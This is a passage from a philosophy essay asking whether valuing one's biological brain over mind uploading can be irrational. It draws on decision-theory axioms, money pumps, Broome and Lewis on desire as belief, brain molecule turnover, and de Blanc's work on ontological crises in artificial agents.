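Many people doubt that Continuity is a requirement of reason, saying they would never risk their lives for $10. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross the street to pick up a $10 note, despite the small chance that a car will kill them. If Ana put her brain above everything else, she couldn't cross a street to see her daughter unless crossing was at least as safe for her brain as staying where she was.

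Some philosophers nevertheless defend theories without Continuity. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches argue for one that gives avoiding a catastrophe absolute priority over ordinary gains. Orri Stefánsson objects that such a theory gives too much weight to trivial differences when the bad outcome comes in degrees. Ana would face the same problem with degrees of risk, since she would have to give up her years with her daughter to make her brain safer by one chance in a billion. Ben would face this problem too if he put his thought patterns above everything else.

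Ana is also unlikely to have a figure as exact as 40 per cent. She may be sure that she would choose the operation if its chance of success were 60 per cent and the upload if the operation's chance were 20 per cent, but be unable to decide in between. This breaks Completeness, but many philosophers think that rationality doesn't require a person to compare every pair of options. A common weaker requirement is that she could fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms. We can then describe her with a range of utilities for uploaded life, say from 0.3 to 0.5. On one popular rule, she may choose either option when the operation's chance of success falls within that range.

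Independence is harder to satisfy. Consider a cautious patient who has the same disease as Ana and, like her, ranks keeping her brain first, being uploaded second and dying last. Her operation has a 50 per cent chance of success, and she chooses the certain upload because she doesn't want to gamble with her life. Then the hospital announces that it can treat only one patient in ten, chosen by lot, whichever treatment they want. Since she will probably die anyway, she decides to try for what she wants most and signs up for the operation. She now has a 5 per cent chance of keeping her brain instead of a 10 per cent chance of being uploaded. Independence forbids this change of mind, because the 90 per cent chance of dying untreated is the same whichever treatment she chooses.

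In 1953 Allais published a similar example about money. Many people would take $2,400 for certain over a lottery that offers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. These choices also break Independence, but they don't seem foolish. Lara Buchak's alternative theory permits them, because it lets how much a bad outcome counts against an option depend on what else might have happened. If she is right, the cautious patient may be rational. But this disagreement is about how to treat risk, and it would arise even if nobody cared about their neurons.

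### A hundred small replacements

Ana's preferences among her three outcomes are coherent, but she can still get into trouble over a series of smaller choices. Suppose the operation cures her. A company that makes artificial neurons then offers her $100 to let it replace one per cent of her brain. She is certain that she would stay conscious and still be herself, and one per cent seems trivial, so she accepts. The company makes the same offer on each of the next ninety-nine days, and she accepts each time for the same reasons. By the end she has earned $10,000 and has no biological neurons left.

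She is appalled. But the company has kept her tissue alive and offers to put it all back for $50,000, and she pays. She has her old brain again and is $40,000 poorer than when she started.

Her preferences run in a circle. If B₀ is her original brain, B₁ is her brain after one replacement, and so on, then:

B₀ ≺ B₁ + $100 ≺ B₂ + $200 ≺ … ≺ B₁₀₀ + $10,000 ≺ B₀ − $40,000 ≺ B₀

She made every choice in the chain willingly, and the last preference is just for having her brain and her $40,000 over having her brain alone. By Transitivity, she would have to prefer her starting situation to itself. Decision theorists call someone in this position a money pump, because the company could repeat the process.

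Foresight might save Ana some money. A "sophisticated chooser" works out what she will want at each later stage and plans accordingly. If Ana foresees that she will pay to undo the replacements, she might have her lawyer forbid the company to make her any offers. But she would then be protecting herself from her own preferences, which would still be circular.

She has set the price too low. If she would pay $50,000 to exchange a silicon brain for her old one, and being a few thousand dollars richer or poorer wouldn't change that, then losing the whole brain is at least $50,000 worse for her than keeping it. The hundred losses must add up to at least that much, so they average at least $500 each and can't all be worth less than $100. If she had charged an average of $500, she could have bought her brain back at the end and lost nothing.

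The loss need not be the same at every step. Ana might believe that her brain survives as long as half of the original tissue does. She could then sell fifty replacements for $5,000, since none of them destroys what she cares about, and refuse the fifty-first, which does. Her view is coherent, though it is hard to believe that the fifty-first per cent matters so much and the fiftieth not at all. She might instead believe that there is a threshold but have no idea where it is. Each replacement then has a one in a hundred chance of causing the whole $50,000 loss, so her average loss is $500, which is again the price to charge.

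The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar predicament in 1990. A man, the "self-torturer", wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has a thousand settings above zero, each so close to the next that he can't feel the difference. Each week he can raise it by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never lower it. Each increase seems worth accepting for the money, yet at the highest settings he will be in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to zero. Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though the next increase will look as attractive as the earlier ones did.

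Ana could do the same, selling ten per cent of her brain for $1,000 and then refusing every further offer. But she has less excuse than the self-torturer for thinking that the next step makes things no worse. He cares about pain, and it is natural to think that a pain is no worse if he can't feel any difference. Ana cares about the tissue itself, whether or not she notices its loss, and she knows that each replacement removes some.

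A few philosophers think that preferences like these can be rational. Larry Temkin argues that different considerations may matter in different comparisons, so that Transitivity can fail. The money might be what matters when Ana compares neighbouring stages, while her brain might be what matters when she compares the first stage with the last. John Broome replies that Transitivity is part of what "better than" means. How good a fully described outcome is shouldn't depend on what we compare it with.

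Ben can lose money in the same way. Suppose he has uploaded, and a company offers him $100 for each of a hundred small edits to his memories, tastes and temperament. Each edit changes him less than an ordinary week does, so he accepts them all. He still wants to keep the mind he began with, and when he reads his old diaries, he finds that he is no longer like the person who wrote them. He pays the company $50,000 to restore him from a backup. He too has lost $40,000, and he can avoid another loss in the same ways, by charging more for the edits or setting a limit on how many he will accept.

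Ben is in greater danger than Ana in one respect. If one of the edits removed his wish to keep his original mind, he would never ask for the backup. He would keep the $10,000 and feel no regret, though by his original standards he would have lost what he valued most. Ana's love of her brain needn't disappear with her neurons, so she can still want them back after the last one is gone.

### Broome on dividing outcomes

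So far, Ana has violated the axioms only when she priced the replacements badly. This suits philosophers who agree with Hume about ends but think that reason requires consistency. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) calls them moderate Humeans. An extreme Humean holds only that no preference can be irrational. A moderate Humean adds that certain *sets* of preferences are irrational, either because they don't fit together as means and ends or because they run in a circle. Broome argues that the moderate position is untenable.

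Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument using Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem circular. Maurice explains that turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly, while turning down Rome would not. He therefore treats staying at home as two different outcomes, depending on which trip he refused. He ranks staying at home after refusing Rome highest and staying at home after refusing mountaineering lowest, so his preferences are no longer circular.

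That seems fair. But if people may always divide outcomes in this way, anyone with circular preferences can avoid violating transitivity by saying that an option is a different outcome each time it appears, so transitivity would forbid nothing. Ana could say that a brain restored after a hundred replacements is a different outcome from an untouched brain, and that she values the restored one over $40,000 more, which would make her deal with the company a good one.

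To prevent this, Broome thinks, we need a principle about which differences between outcomes can matter. We could count two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could divide outcomes as finely as we like, but require people to be indifferent between them when nothing makes a preference rational. Either principle implies that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean denies. Broome therefore concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

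If Broome is right, some differences can't rationally matter, but it doesn't follow that the difference between neurons and silicon is one of them. Ana's friends could argue that it is when all of a person's thoughts are the same, and that she is therefore required to give uploaded life a utility of 1. But as Kim quotes him, Broome thinks a preference between two alternatives is rational only if they differ in some good or bad respect. Ana thinks the survival of her living brain is good, and her friends would have to show that it isn't. Her preferences among the three outcomes were also coherent from the start, so she didn't invent the distinction between her brain and an upload to escape a contradiction.

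The Humean can also resist the argument. James Dreier suggests that Maurice may divide the outcomes only if he cares about the difference. If he had never noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, or had noticed but didn't care about looking cowardly, they would be irrational. Dreier's test is to ask Maurice about a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and the kind of staying at home that involves refusing Rome, with no cowardice in it. If he would prefer to stay at home, his preferences are in order.

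Mamou objects that the test sometimes gives the wrong answer. He imagines a woman with the same three preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. However we describe staying at home, she would never prefer it to going to the mountains, so she fails the test. Yet her preferences seem just as reasonable as his.

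A better version of the reply would test the distinction the person herself relies on. Ana claims to value a restored brain over an untouched one by more than $40,000. We can ask whether she would pay $40,000 for surgeons to take out a healthy brain and put it back. If she would refuse, she doesn't care about restoration for its own sake, and her preferences are still circular. This test doesn't require anyone to tell her which differences ought to matter. If she replied that she values restoration only after a hundred paid replacements, we could test that claim too. Perhaps someone could sincerely care about every distinction needed to avoid circular preferences, and a Humean would have to call that person coherent. But actual people don't care about so many distinctions, so Transitivity would still constrain them.

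Kim has a different doubt about Broome's argument. He questions whether describing options more finely can always remove an inconsistency. If the new descriptions only add detail about the same options, a person's preferences among them should match her earlier ones. If they don't match, at least one set of preferences is mistaken, and adding detail won't make both coherent.

Mamou answers that Broome expects too much of decision theory. When we apply the theory to a choice, we assume that our description of it includes everything the person cares about. If the description includes only home, Rome and mountains, and that is all Maurice cares about, then he is irrational. If he also cares about cowardice, we described his choice badly. Maurice can't claim that both descriptions are complete. We need a separate theory of how to represent choices to determine which one is correct, and moderate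 Humeanism, as Mamou understands it, is neutral on that question. He admits that someone might still argue against the Humean at this earlier stage, when we are deciding how to describe the choice. That is a large concession, because Ana's friends object to her caring about neurons at all, and they would do so before anyone drew up a table of outcomes.

### How far coherence has to reach

The case against Ana's dealings with the company assumes that her preferences on all hundred and one occasions should fit together. Kim argues that coherence is primarily a more local demand. He begins with experiments in which people's preferences change depending on how they are asked. In one, college students chose between a job paying $31,500 with fifteen days of holiday and one paying $36,500 with five days. Most chose the higher salary. When later asked what salary would make a job with five days of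 holiday exactly as good as the first job, most named a figure above $36,500. By that measure, they preferred the job with the longer holiday.

Kim takes such results to suggest that people often construct their preferences for the choice at hand instead of consulting an existing list. He also thinks it makes no sense to require that all of a person's preferences cohere. To have preferences about everything, she would have to consider complete descriptions of how the world might be, down to the position of every particle, which nobody can do. Even considering everything relevant to how to spend a weekend may be too much. He therefore applies the basic requirement to one decision at a time. A person adopts a goal, the goal determines which of her values count and how much, and her preferences should be coherent in light of it.

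By this standard Ana did nothing wrong on any particular day, because each choice suited the goal she had at the time. She accepted the company's offer of $100 because she wanted to earn some money without losing much of her brain. Later, when she had no neurons left and wanted them back, she paid for them.

Kim recognises that this view would be far too lenient on its own. He imagines a man choosing between two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which also guarantees him a flogging. If the man's only goal is to make money, he can be indifferent between the bets. Kim replies that the man has chosen his goal badly, because he could have aimed to make money *and* avoid pain, and would have done no worse by his own standards however things turned out. Kim also thinks that people who reverse their preferences have usually chosen their goals badly across a series of decisions, because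 they have no coherent strategy. He notes that reversals disappear when experimenters turn people into money pumps, since anyone who wants to stop losing money has to think about the series as a whole.

Ana made this kind of mistake. Each day she should have asked how many replacements she was willing to sell in total. People make the same sort of mistake when they spend their savings on small purchases, and Ana can correct hers without caring any less about her brain.

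We can always ask what to aim at in choosing our goals, so the questions could go on forever. Kim answers that a person can adopt some goals at every level. His example is a man who aims to be a good son, and who also aims to be a good son when deciding what to aim at. Ana could treat keeping her living brain in the same way. Kim would have no objection, because he lets a person's own values, rather than an outside standard of goodness, determine which consequences count. Broome does have an outside standard, and he would ask Ana what is good about keeping a living brain.

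## Whether evidence can count against a terminal value

In expected-utility theory, evidence can change what Ana should choose by changing her credences, which are her degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Her utilities for the outcomes stay the same, even if her friends hope to answer Broome's question by showing her research on brains and uploads until she stops caring what she is made of.

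### How evidence changes the value of a means

Suppose Ana is no longer sure that the scan will work. Her credence that it will is 0.5, and she will die if it fails. Her utilities are still 1 for life in her own brain, 0.4 for uploaded life and 0 for death. The operation has a 30 per cent chance of success, so its expected utility is 0.3. Uploading has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so she chooses the operation.

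Then she reads the results of a new trial. She thinks there was a 90 per cent chance of such good results if the scan would work on her, and a 10 per cent chance if it wouldn't. The standard rule for learning, called conditionalisation, is that her new credence in any claim X should equal the credence she had in X given the evidence E:

P_new(X) = P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

Her new credence that the scan will work is therefore (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The expected utility of uploading rises to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so she should now choose the upload, even though she loves her brain as much as she did before she read about the trial.

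The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in Savage's version of the theory, utility measures a person's fundamental desires for ultimate outcomes, and expected utility measures her preferences among uncertain prospects. The trial changed only the expected utility. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) makes a related point about desires in general. If a proposition is so specific that it is true in only one possible world, how much someone desires it doesn't depend on her beliefs, because it leaves nothing for her to be uncertain about.

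Ordinary desires are much less specific. Ana's wish that her brain should survive covers futures in which she is well and futures in which she is in constant pain. If her doctors tell her that pain is likely, her wish will weaken. She has only learned which of these futures to expect, though it may look as if evidence has weakened a terminal value. As Kim points out, nobody can hold a complete description of a future in mind. It can therefore be hard to tell whether someone has changed her values or only filled in a detail.

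Decision theory has a rule for revising credences but none for revising utilities. If Ana comes home from a lecture on neuroscience and no longer cares about her neurons, a decision theorist can record that her desires have changed, but can't say that she has corrected a mistake. A Humean can't use this to prove that evidence never bears on ultimate ends, because the theory's founders left out any such connection. An opponent could add one by proposing that a rational person's desires must match her beliefs about what is good, though David Lewis argued that the most obvious rule of this kind is impossible to follow.

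### Lewis's argument

*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1988, reprinted 1999) begins with a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend and a pleasure to work with. Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing him would be good. An anti-Humean will say that a belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. You want to hire the best candidate, though you feel no enthusiasm about it, and this cold desire moved you. Lewis could also say that a cold desire moved Ana if she loved her brain but chose uploading because she thought it was for the best.

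Perhaps, though, the cold desire just *is* the belief that something would be good. Lewis states this idea precisely using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people have desires about propositions. The desirability of a proposition A, written V(A), is an average of the desirabilities of the different ways in which A could be true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true:

V(A) = Σ V(Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ | A)

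Suppose Ana thinks that if her brain survives, she has an 80 per cent chance of being well, which has a desirability of 1, and a 20 per cent chance of being in pain, which has a desirability of 0.5. Her brain's survival then has a desirability of 0.9.

Let A be the proposition that her brain survives and G the proposition that its survival would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that V(A), how strongly she should desire A, equals P(G), her confidence in G, on a scale from 0 to 1, and similarly for everything else she might want. If she is 70 per cent confident in G, she should desire A to degree 0.7. Her friends should like this thesis, because anything that lowered her confidence in G would also lower how strongly she should desire A.

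Lewis gave a simpler version of his argument in a second paper, in 1996. It goes as follows:

1. The equation must still hold after Ana learns something. If she learns that A is true, her new desire for A must equal her new credence in G, which is P(G | A).
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much she desires it. Philosophers call this assumption Invariance.
3. Her desire for A was P(G) before she learned A and is P(G | A) afterwards. Since it hasn't changed, P(G | A) = P(G).
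4. But she can easily learn something else that makes P(G | A) and P(G) different.

Suppose Ana begins with a credence of one half in A and one half in G, and treats them as independent. An adviser whom she trusts completely then tells her that at least one of the two is true, without telling her which. She rules out the case in which both are false and divides her credence equally among the rest:

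| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Her brain survives, and its survival would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Her brain survives, and its survival would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Her brain doesn't survive, but its survival would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Her brain doesn't survive, and its survival would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that her brain's survival would be good is now 2/3. But if she supposes that her brain will survive, her credence that this would be good is still 1/2. The equation and Invariance together require these two credences to be equal. She has updated correctly, so she has to abandon either the equation or Invariance, and Lewis abandons the equation.

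The equation can hold when a person has already made up her mind about everything relevant, or when she doesn't prefer anything to anything else. These are the trivial cases named in the title of *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995). A looser equation doesn't help much. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) claims that the argument also works against the view that desires are merely close to beliefs about goodness, or proportional to them, since new information can move the two far apart in either direction.

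Lewis's original 1988 argument used a more general rule for learning, which covers evidence that shifts a person's credences without making her certain of anything. Under this rule, her credence in G changes linearly, while the desirability of A changes as a ratio of two linear functions. The two can therefore be equal before the shift and differ after it.

### Replies to Lewis

Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), reject Invariance, which they think is inconsistent with the decision theory that Lewis was using. Jeffrey's V is often understood as news value, or how much a person would welcome the news that something is true. It is no news that either Ana's brain will survive or it won't, so the desirability of that whole proposition should stay constant, whatever she learns. Jeffrey set it at zero:

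V(A) × P(A) + V(not A) × P(not A) = 0

As Ana becomes more confident that her brain will survive, P(not A) approaches zero and so does the second term, so V(A) must approach zero too. If she is almost sure that her brain is safe, hearing that it is will hardly excite her, though hearing that it isn't would be dreadful. Similarly, she would pay a great deal for an operation to save her brain, but nothing if her brain were already safe. She still ranks keeping her brain above losing it, so her values haven't changed in any interesting sense.

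Lewis defended Invariance by imagining possibilities described so fully that they include all the truths about what is good. He asked how good it would be if pain were the only good thing and we were all about to suffer terribly for ever, and he thought he had to say that it would be very good. He gave this possibility almost no credence, but his own opinion of pain did not affect how he valued it. If people value every fully described possibility in this way, learning what is true can't change the value they give to any of them. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this defence requires propositions that make claims about their own goodness. An anti-Humean can believe that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without believing that such strange propositions exist.

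But rejecting Invariance doesn't save the simple equation. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are sailing with two friends who both fall overboard. You are nearly certain that saving each one would be good, and saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. The equation then implies that your credence that saving both would be good should be nearly 2, but no credence can be greater than 1. If six friends fell overboard, your credence that saving any particular one would be good could be no higher than 1/6. The equation fails because things can be good to different degrees, but a credence that something would be good measures only confidence.

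Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a better rule, that a rational person's desire for something should equal its *expected* goodness. If Ana is 60 per cent confident that her brain's survival would have a goodness of 10, and 40 per cent confident that it would have none, she should desire it to degree 6. Broome argues that this rule is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that the rule is consistent with decision theory, provided that the meaning of a claim about value can change with a person's state of mind.

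Hájek and Pettit use a similar idea to defend the original equation. Lewis assumed that "her brain's survival would be good" expresses the same proposition however a person's credences change. On some theories of value it doesn't. According to one kind of subjectivism, when Ana says that something is good she means that she approves of it. The proposition whose credence has to match the strength of her desire may then change whenever her state of mind does, and Lewis's argument no longer shows that the credence and the desire will stop matching. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it "too easy", because if we may choose a new proposition for every state of mind, we can nearly always find one with the right credence. Hájek and Pettit answer that actual theories of goodness and rightness limit the choice.

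On the subjectivist version, "good" means "approved of by the speaker", so Ana's belief that her brain is worth keeping is a belief about her own attitudes, and a friend who says it isn't worth keeping doesn't contradict her. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they have similar minds can still treat such a difference as a sign that somebody has made a mistake, perhaps because they lack information. That would give Ana and her friends a reason to discuss their difference, but it wouldn't show which of them was mistaken.

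Bradley and List keep the equation by separating facts from values. They describe each possible world as a complete factual state paired with a complete set of truths about what is good. Suppose a person's credence in each pair is her credence in the factual part multiplied by her credence in the evaluative part. Learning a fact then never changes her credence in a purely evaluative claim, and the equation and Invariance can both hold for suitable factual propositions. The message that upset Ana's credences, "either your brain will survive or its survival would be good", combines a factual claim with an evaluative one.

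This solution offers little to anyone who wants to change Ana's mind with brain research. If her credences have the structure that Bradley and List describe, no discovery about neurons can alter her credence about how good a fully described life in her brain would be. Only evidence about goodness itself, such as a moral argument or the opinion of somebody with good judgement, could change her mind. But credences needn't have this structure. Bradley and List imagine people who are bad at sprinting but good at the high jump, and who would like the standard of athletic excellence to favour high jumpers. If these athletes learn that they will run a fast time after all, they might prefer a different standard. When facts and values are connected like this, Bradley and List see no reason to accept Invariance.

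Philosophers also disagree about whether a different decision theory would help. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek argue that an anti-Humean can escape Lewis's result by adopting a causal decision theory, which is based on what actions cause rather than what they are evidence for, or by pointing out that the result concerns only extremely idealised agents. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that versions of Lewis's argument still apply under many causal theories, and that the one theory under which they don't has other problems. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, thinks Lewis's original argument is unsound.

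Lewis's result therefore gives Hume only modest support. It refutes an exact equation between desires and one kind of belief, given assumptions that Lewis's critics have good reason to doubt. Lewis himself said he was defending Hume against one sort of opponent. The result may not even favour Humeans over their rivals, as Bradley and Stefánsson point out. A Humean could reasonably think that rational people desire things to the extent they believe those things will satisfy their considered desires. That rule has the same form as the equation, so if Lewis's argument works, it refutes the Humean's rule too. A Humean can also accept that rationality requires desires to match beliefs about goodness, as long as the beliefs don't produce the desires by themselves.

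If Broome's rule is right, evidence can count against valuing something for its own sake, provided it is evidence that the thing isn't good. Ana's friends would still have to find such evidence. Most people who argue about uploading appeal to ordinary facts, which matter most when a value that seems terminal actually depends on a belief.

### Values that rest on a belief

Some defenders of uploading say that nobody really values their biological body for its own sake. In their view, people want their consciousness to continue, and they protect their bodies because they assume it will end when the body is destroyed. These defenders predict that people will lose interest in their bodies once they understand that their consciousness can continue without them.

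That is probably true of many people. If a woman refuses to upload because she expects to black out while a stranger wakes up with her memories, she is worried about blacking out. If she is wrong about what would happen, her value depends on a false supposition, and Hume let us call such values unreasonable. Whether she is wrong depends partly on whether consciousness needs biology.

But the claim is about everybody, and its defenders rarely offer evidence that it holds so widely. Someone may start protecting his body for the sake of his soul, stop believing in souls, and find that he still cares about his body. Similarly, a man who learned to love church music as a believer can go on loving it as an atheist. In both cases, a false belief explains how the person came to have the value, but the value is real and no longer depends on that belief.

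To test whether Ana values her brain for its own sake, we should make the operation and the upload equal in everything else she cares about, because she might have reasons to refuse the upload even if she were certain of surviving it. We stipulate that both are certain to work and that, either way, she will be conscious and still herself, she will live for the same number of years, and her daughter will be equally happy. Then we ask whether she would pay anything to have the operation instead. If she wouldn't pay even a dollar, she has been valuing her brain as a means. If she would pay $20,000, she values something other than those benefits at that amount.

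We should also ask whether she wants the brain without its benefits. Suppose she has uploaded by a method that leaves the brain alive but permanently unconscious, and the hospital offers to maintain it for $1,000 a year. If she accepts, and has no hope of using it again, she evidently values the organ itself. If she refuses, she may still have valued it for its own sake, but only while it did her thinking. Similarly, someone can love a house for its own sake while their family lives there and feel nothing for it after the family moves out.

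Ana may agree, for the sake of argument, that the upload would be her, but not really believe it, and still imagine uploading as the end of her experience. We can't tell from her earlier figure of 40 per cent whether she is doing this. Imagine a patient who cares only about surviving and has a credence of 0.4 that she would survive uploading. She gives survival a utility of 1, so uploading is worth 0.4 to her, and she too will say that the operation is exactly as attractive as uploading when it has a 40 per cent chance of success. She and Ana will make all the same choices about the operation, although her reason is doubt that she would survive uploading and Ana's is attachment to her body.

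More evidence can distinguish the doubter from Ana. If the doubter's credence that she would survive rises to 0.95, her figure should rise to 95 per cent. If Ana's credence was already close to 1, the same evidence should leave her figure near 40. So if a person grows more confident that she would survive uploading but no more willing to upload, a mistake about survival becomes a less plausible explanation for her refusal.

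Suppose a woman who loves her brain for its own sake believes that she survives dreamless sleep, and that she would survive if surgeons moved her brain into another body or replaced a single neuron with an artificial one that did the same job. A critic may say that her beliefs about herself contradict one another unless she accepts that she is a pattern. Perhaps some people's beliefs do conflict in this way, but she could resolve the conflict by deciding instead that she would survive the first few replacements but not the last, or that she is a living brain, which sleep doesn't destroy. More importantly, she could accept that she is a pattern and still love the brain that now carries it, because her love is not a belief about what she is.

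Critics sometimes compare someone who values her body for its own sake with a man who counts his house as part of himself and won't leave it because he thinks he would cease to exist. He is plainly confused. But if he knows exactly what would happen if he left and simply wants to stay, no fact about leaving or about consciousness will show him that he is wrong, though we may still think his life is sad.

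### The turnover of the brain's molecules

People who want to talk someone out of valuing her substrate often tell her that she has already lost it. Cells constantly break down their proteins and build new ones. A typical protein in a mouse's brain has a half-life of about ten days, although rates vary widely between proteins and biologists know less about human brains. With a half-life of exactly ten days, fewer than one in a thousand of the original molecules would remain after a hundred days. Cells replace their water even faster.

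Some molecules last much longer, so it is an exaggeration to say that nobody has any of the matter she was born with. Certain proteins in the nuclei of neurons, including parts of the pores through which molecules enter and leave, can last for months or years. Most neurons in the human cerebral cortex form before or soon after birth and never divide again. Because they don't copy their DNA to divide, much of it may be about as old as the person, although they do repair it.

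These facts matter most to someone who values her particular atoms. If she thought her brain had contained the same atoms since childhood, she was mostly wrong, and she may stop valuing them when she finds out. She could instead value only the long-lived molecules, but few people who say they love their brains have those molecules in mind.

Even so, the turnover of atoms in the body doesn't show that attachment to them is irrational. People cherish cut flowers and sandcastles, knowing that they won't last. Someone who really valued her present atoms could never satisfy that value for long, and she might have reason to want to be rid of it.

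Someone who values her brain, her organism or living neurons in general does not lose what she values through molecular turnover. A brain survives the replacement of its molecules, as a river survives the replacement of its water, and an organism would be in danger if the exchange stopped.

Your pattern of thought persists as your atoms are replaced, but so do your brain and the animal. So even if your atoms change every few months and you still care about yourself, it doesn't follow that your pattern is what you care about.

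### Particles without identities

The other scientific argument comes from quantum physics. All electrons have the same mass, charge and amount of spin. That alone wouldn't stop us from telling them apart, since two coins can look exactly alike and still be different coins. Two tossed coins can land in four ways, and two of those give one head and one tail, because either coin can be the head. For two photons that can each be in either of two states, physicists count only three arrangements, because having one photon in each state counts as a single arrangement. Experiments agree with this way of counting.

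For two particles of the same kind at positions x₁ and x₂, the quantum description ψ satisfies

|ψ(x₁, x₂)|² = |ψ(x₂, x₁)|²

This means that exchanging the particles' labels doesn't change the probability of finding one in each place. On the usual interpretation, there is no further fact about which particle is which. If a woman wanted a particular electron in her brain rather than another in exactly the same state, her wish would not correspond to any real difference between them.

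Her wish may still have a sensible replacement. Physicists can distinguish electrons by location if they are far enough apart, as with one in her head and one on the moon. She might decide that she wants her brain to keep its present matter and not suddenly exchange it for matter from elsewhere. This wish concerns the matter's location and history, so it doesn't require electrons to have individual identities. Turnover still frustrates it, but the obstacle is now biological.

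Someone who values her brain, her organism or living matter in general can accept all this. A brain's structure and history distinguish it from other brains, so we can tell whose brain it is without settling any questions about electrons. At most, the lack of particle identities shows that the teletransporter's duplicate need not be made of the wrong particles. It doesn't make uploading any less of a change, because a computer running a simulation of Ana's brain differs from her brain in what it is made of and how its parts are arranged, however the particles are labelled.

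### When better physics has no place for the thing valued

The woman who wanted her own electrons faces a more general problem, because she described what she wanted using a picture of the world that turned out to be wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) discusses this problem in artificial agents. A programmer may define an agent's goal in terms of the agent's ontology, which is its model of what the world contains. If the agent then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

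One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, because a new theory of physics doesn't change its stream of inputs. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since we usually care about the world and use perceptions as signs of it. Ana would agree, because she values having a living brain, not just the experience of seeming to have one, which a good enough illusion could provide.

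De Blanc's own method translates the goal from the old model into the new one. Suppose U gives a utility to every state in the old model. We look for a function φ that matches each new state with the old states it most resembles, then value the new state by the utility of its match, U(φ(state)). If the match is probabilistic, we average the utilities of the possible matches, weighted by their probabilities. To find φ, de Blanc tries to make each model a good simulation of the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate that result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about what the agent will perceive. A computer searches for the translation that minimizes the total mismatch.

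He tested this on an agent that at first believes it is in a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can perceive only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that there are five squares. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end. The program matched the middle square, which had no clear counterpart, about equally with the second and third old squares.

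If the original goal had been to stand on the second square, the translation would have given the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. An agent can therefore know what to do in most of its new world and have only a partial preference about the rest.

Ana could treat her own values in the same way. Her brain is like the end of the corridor. Quantum physics gives a very different account of what brains are made of, but something in that account still grows, uses energy, responds to injury and sits inside her skull, so she has little difficulty finding what she cares about. The woman who wanted a particular electron has more difficulty. In her old picture, one state had "her" electron in her head and a similar electron on the moon, and another state had the two exchanged. The new physics has only one state, with an electron in each place. It matches the two old states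 equally well, so its utility is halfway between theirs. No better arrangement is possible, so her preference between the two electrons no longer affects her decisions.

That is about as close as physics comes to refuting a terminal value. It leaves her with no options to choose between, though it doesn't show that she was wrong to care.

De Blanc acknowledges that his method works only for simple models with a finite number of states, and that it would take far too much computation for large ones. He notes that people also go through ontological crises, and suggests studying how they deal with them. He also admits that someone might, with a little strain, think the agent in the corridor should stop one square short of the right-hand end, because the corridor is longer than expected. The agent's discovery that there are five squares doesn't settle whether its programmer cared about the end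 of the corridor or about the fourth square from the left.

The man who stops believing in his soul faces a similar choice, with much more at stake. He thought that his soul did his thinking, that there could only ever be one of it, and that it belonged to one living body. Nothing he now believes in fits all three descriptions. His thought patterns plausibly fit the first, but a computer could hold two copies of them. His brain does his thinking and belongs to his body, but it won't outlive that body, as he had hoped his soul would. He may agree with a defender of uploading that the thinking was the part that mattered. If he says instead that he cared most about being this one living creature, neuroscience can correct his beliefs about how the creature works, but it can't settle which part of his old belief he ought to miss.

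## The argument that thought patterns serve every goal and bodies do not

The man who no longer believes in souls might decide what to care about by asking what is useful to him. His thoughts help him with almost everything he does, and if a computer could do his thinking, he would have little further use for his brain. The LessWrong commenter who put biological substrates in the same category as paperclips argued in much this way. Spelled out, the argument is:

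1. Whatever a person's goals are, she is nearly always more likely to achieve them if her thought patterns continue.
2. Keeping her biological substrate as well does nothing more for her goals, unless keeping it is one of them.
3. It is more rational to value something that serves nearly all of one's goals than something that serves none of one's other goals.
4. So it is more rational to value the continuation of one's thought patterns than to value one's substrate for its own sake.

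The commenter never stated the third premise, but the argument needs it because the first two only describe what is useful. The commenter mentioned an exception to the second premise but considered it highly artificial. If a villain called Dr Evil threatened to do something terrible unless you kept your substrate, the substrate would be useful to you whatever you wanted.

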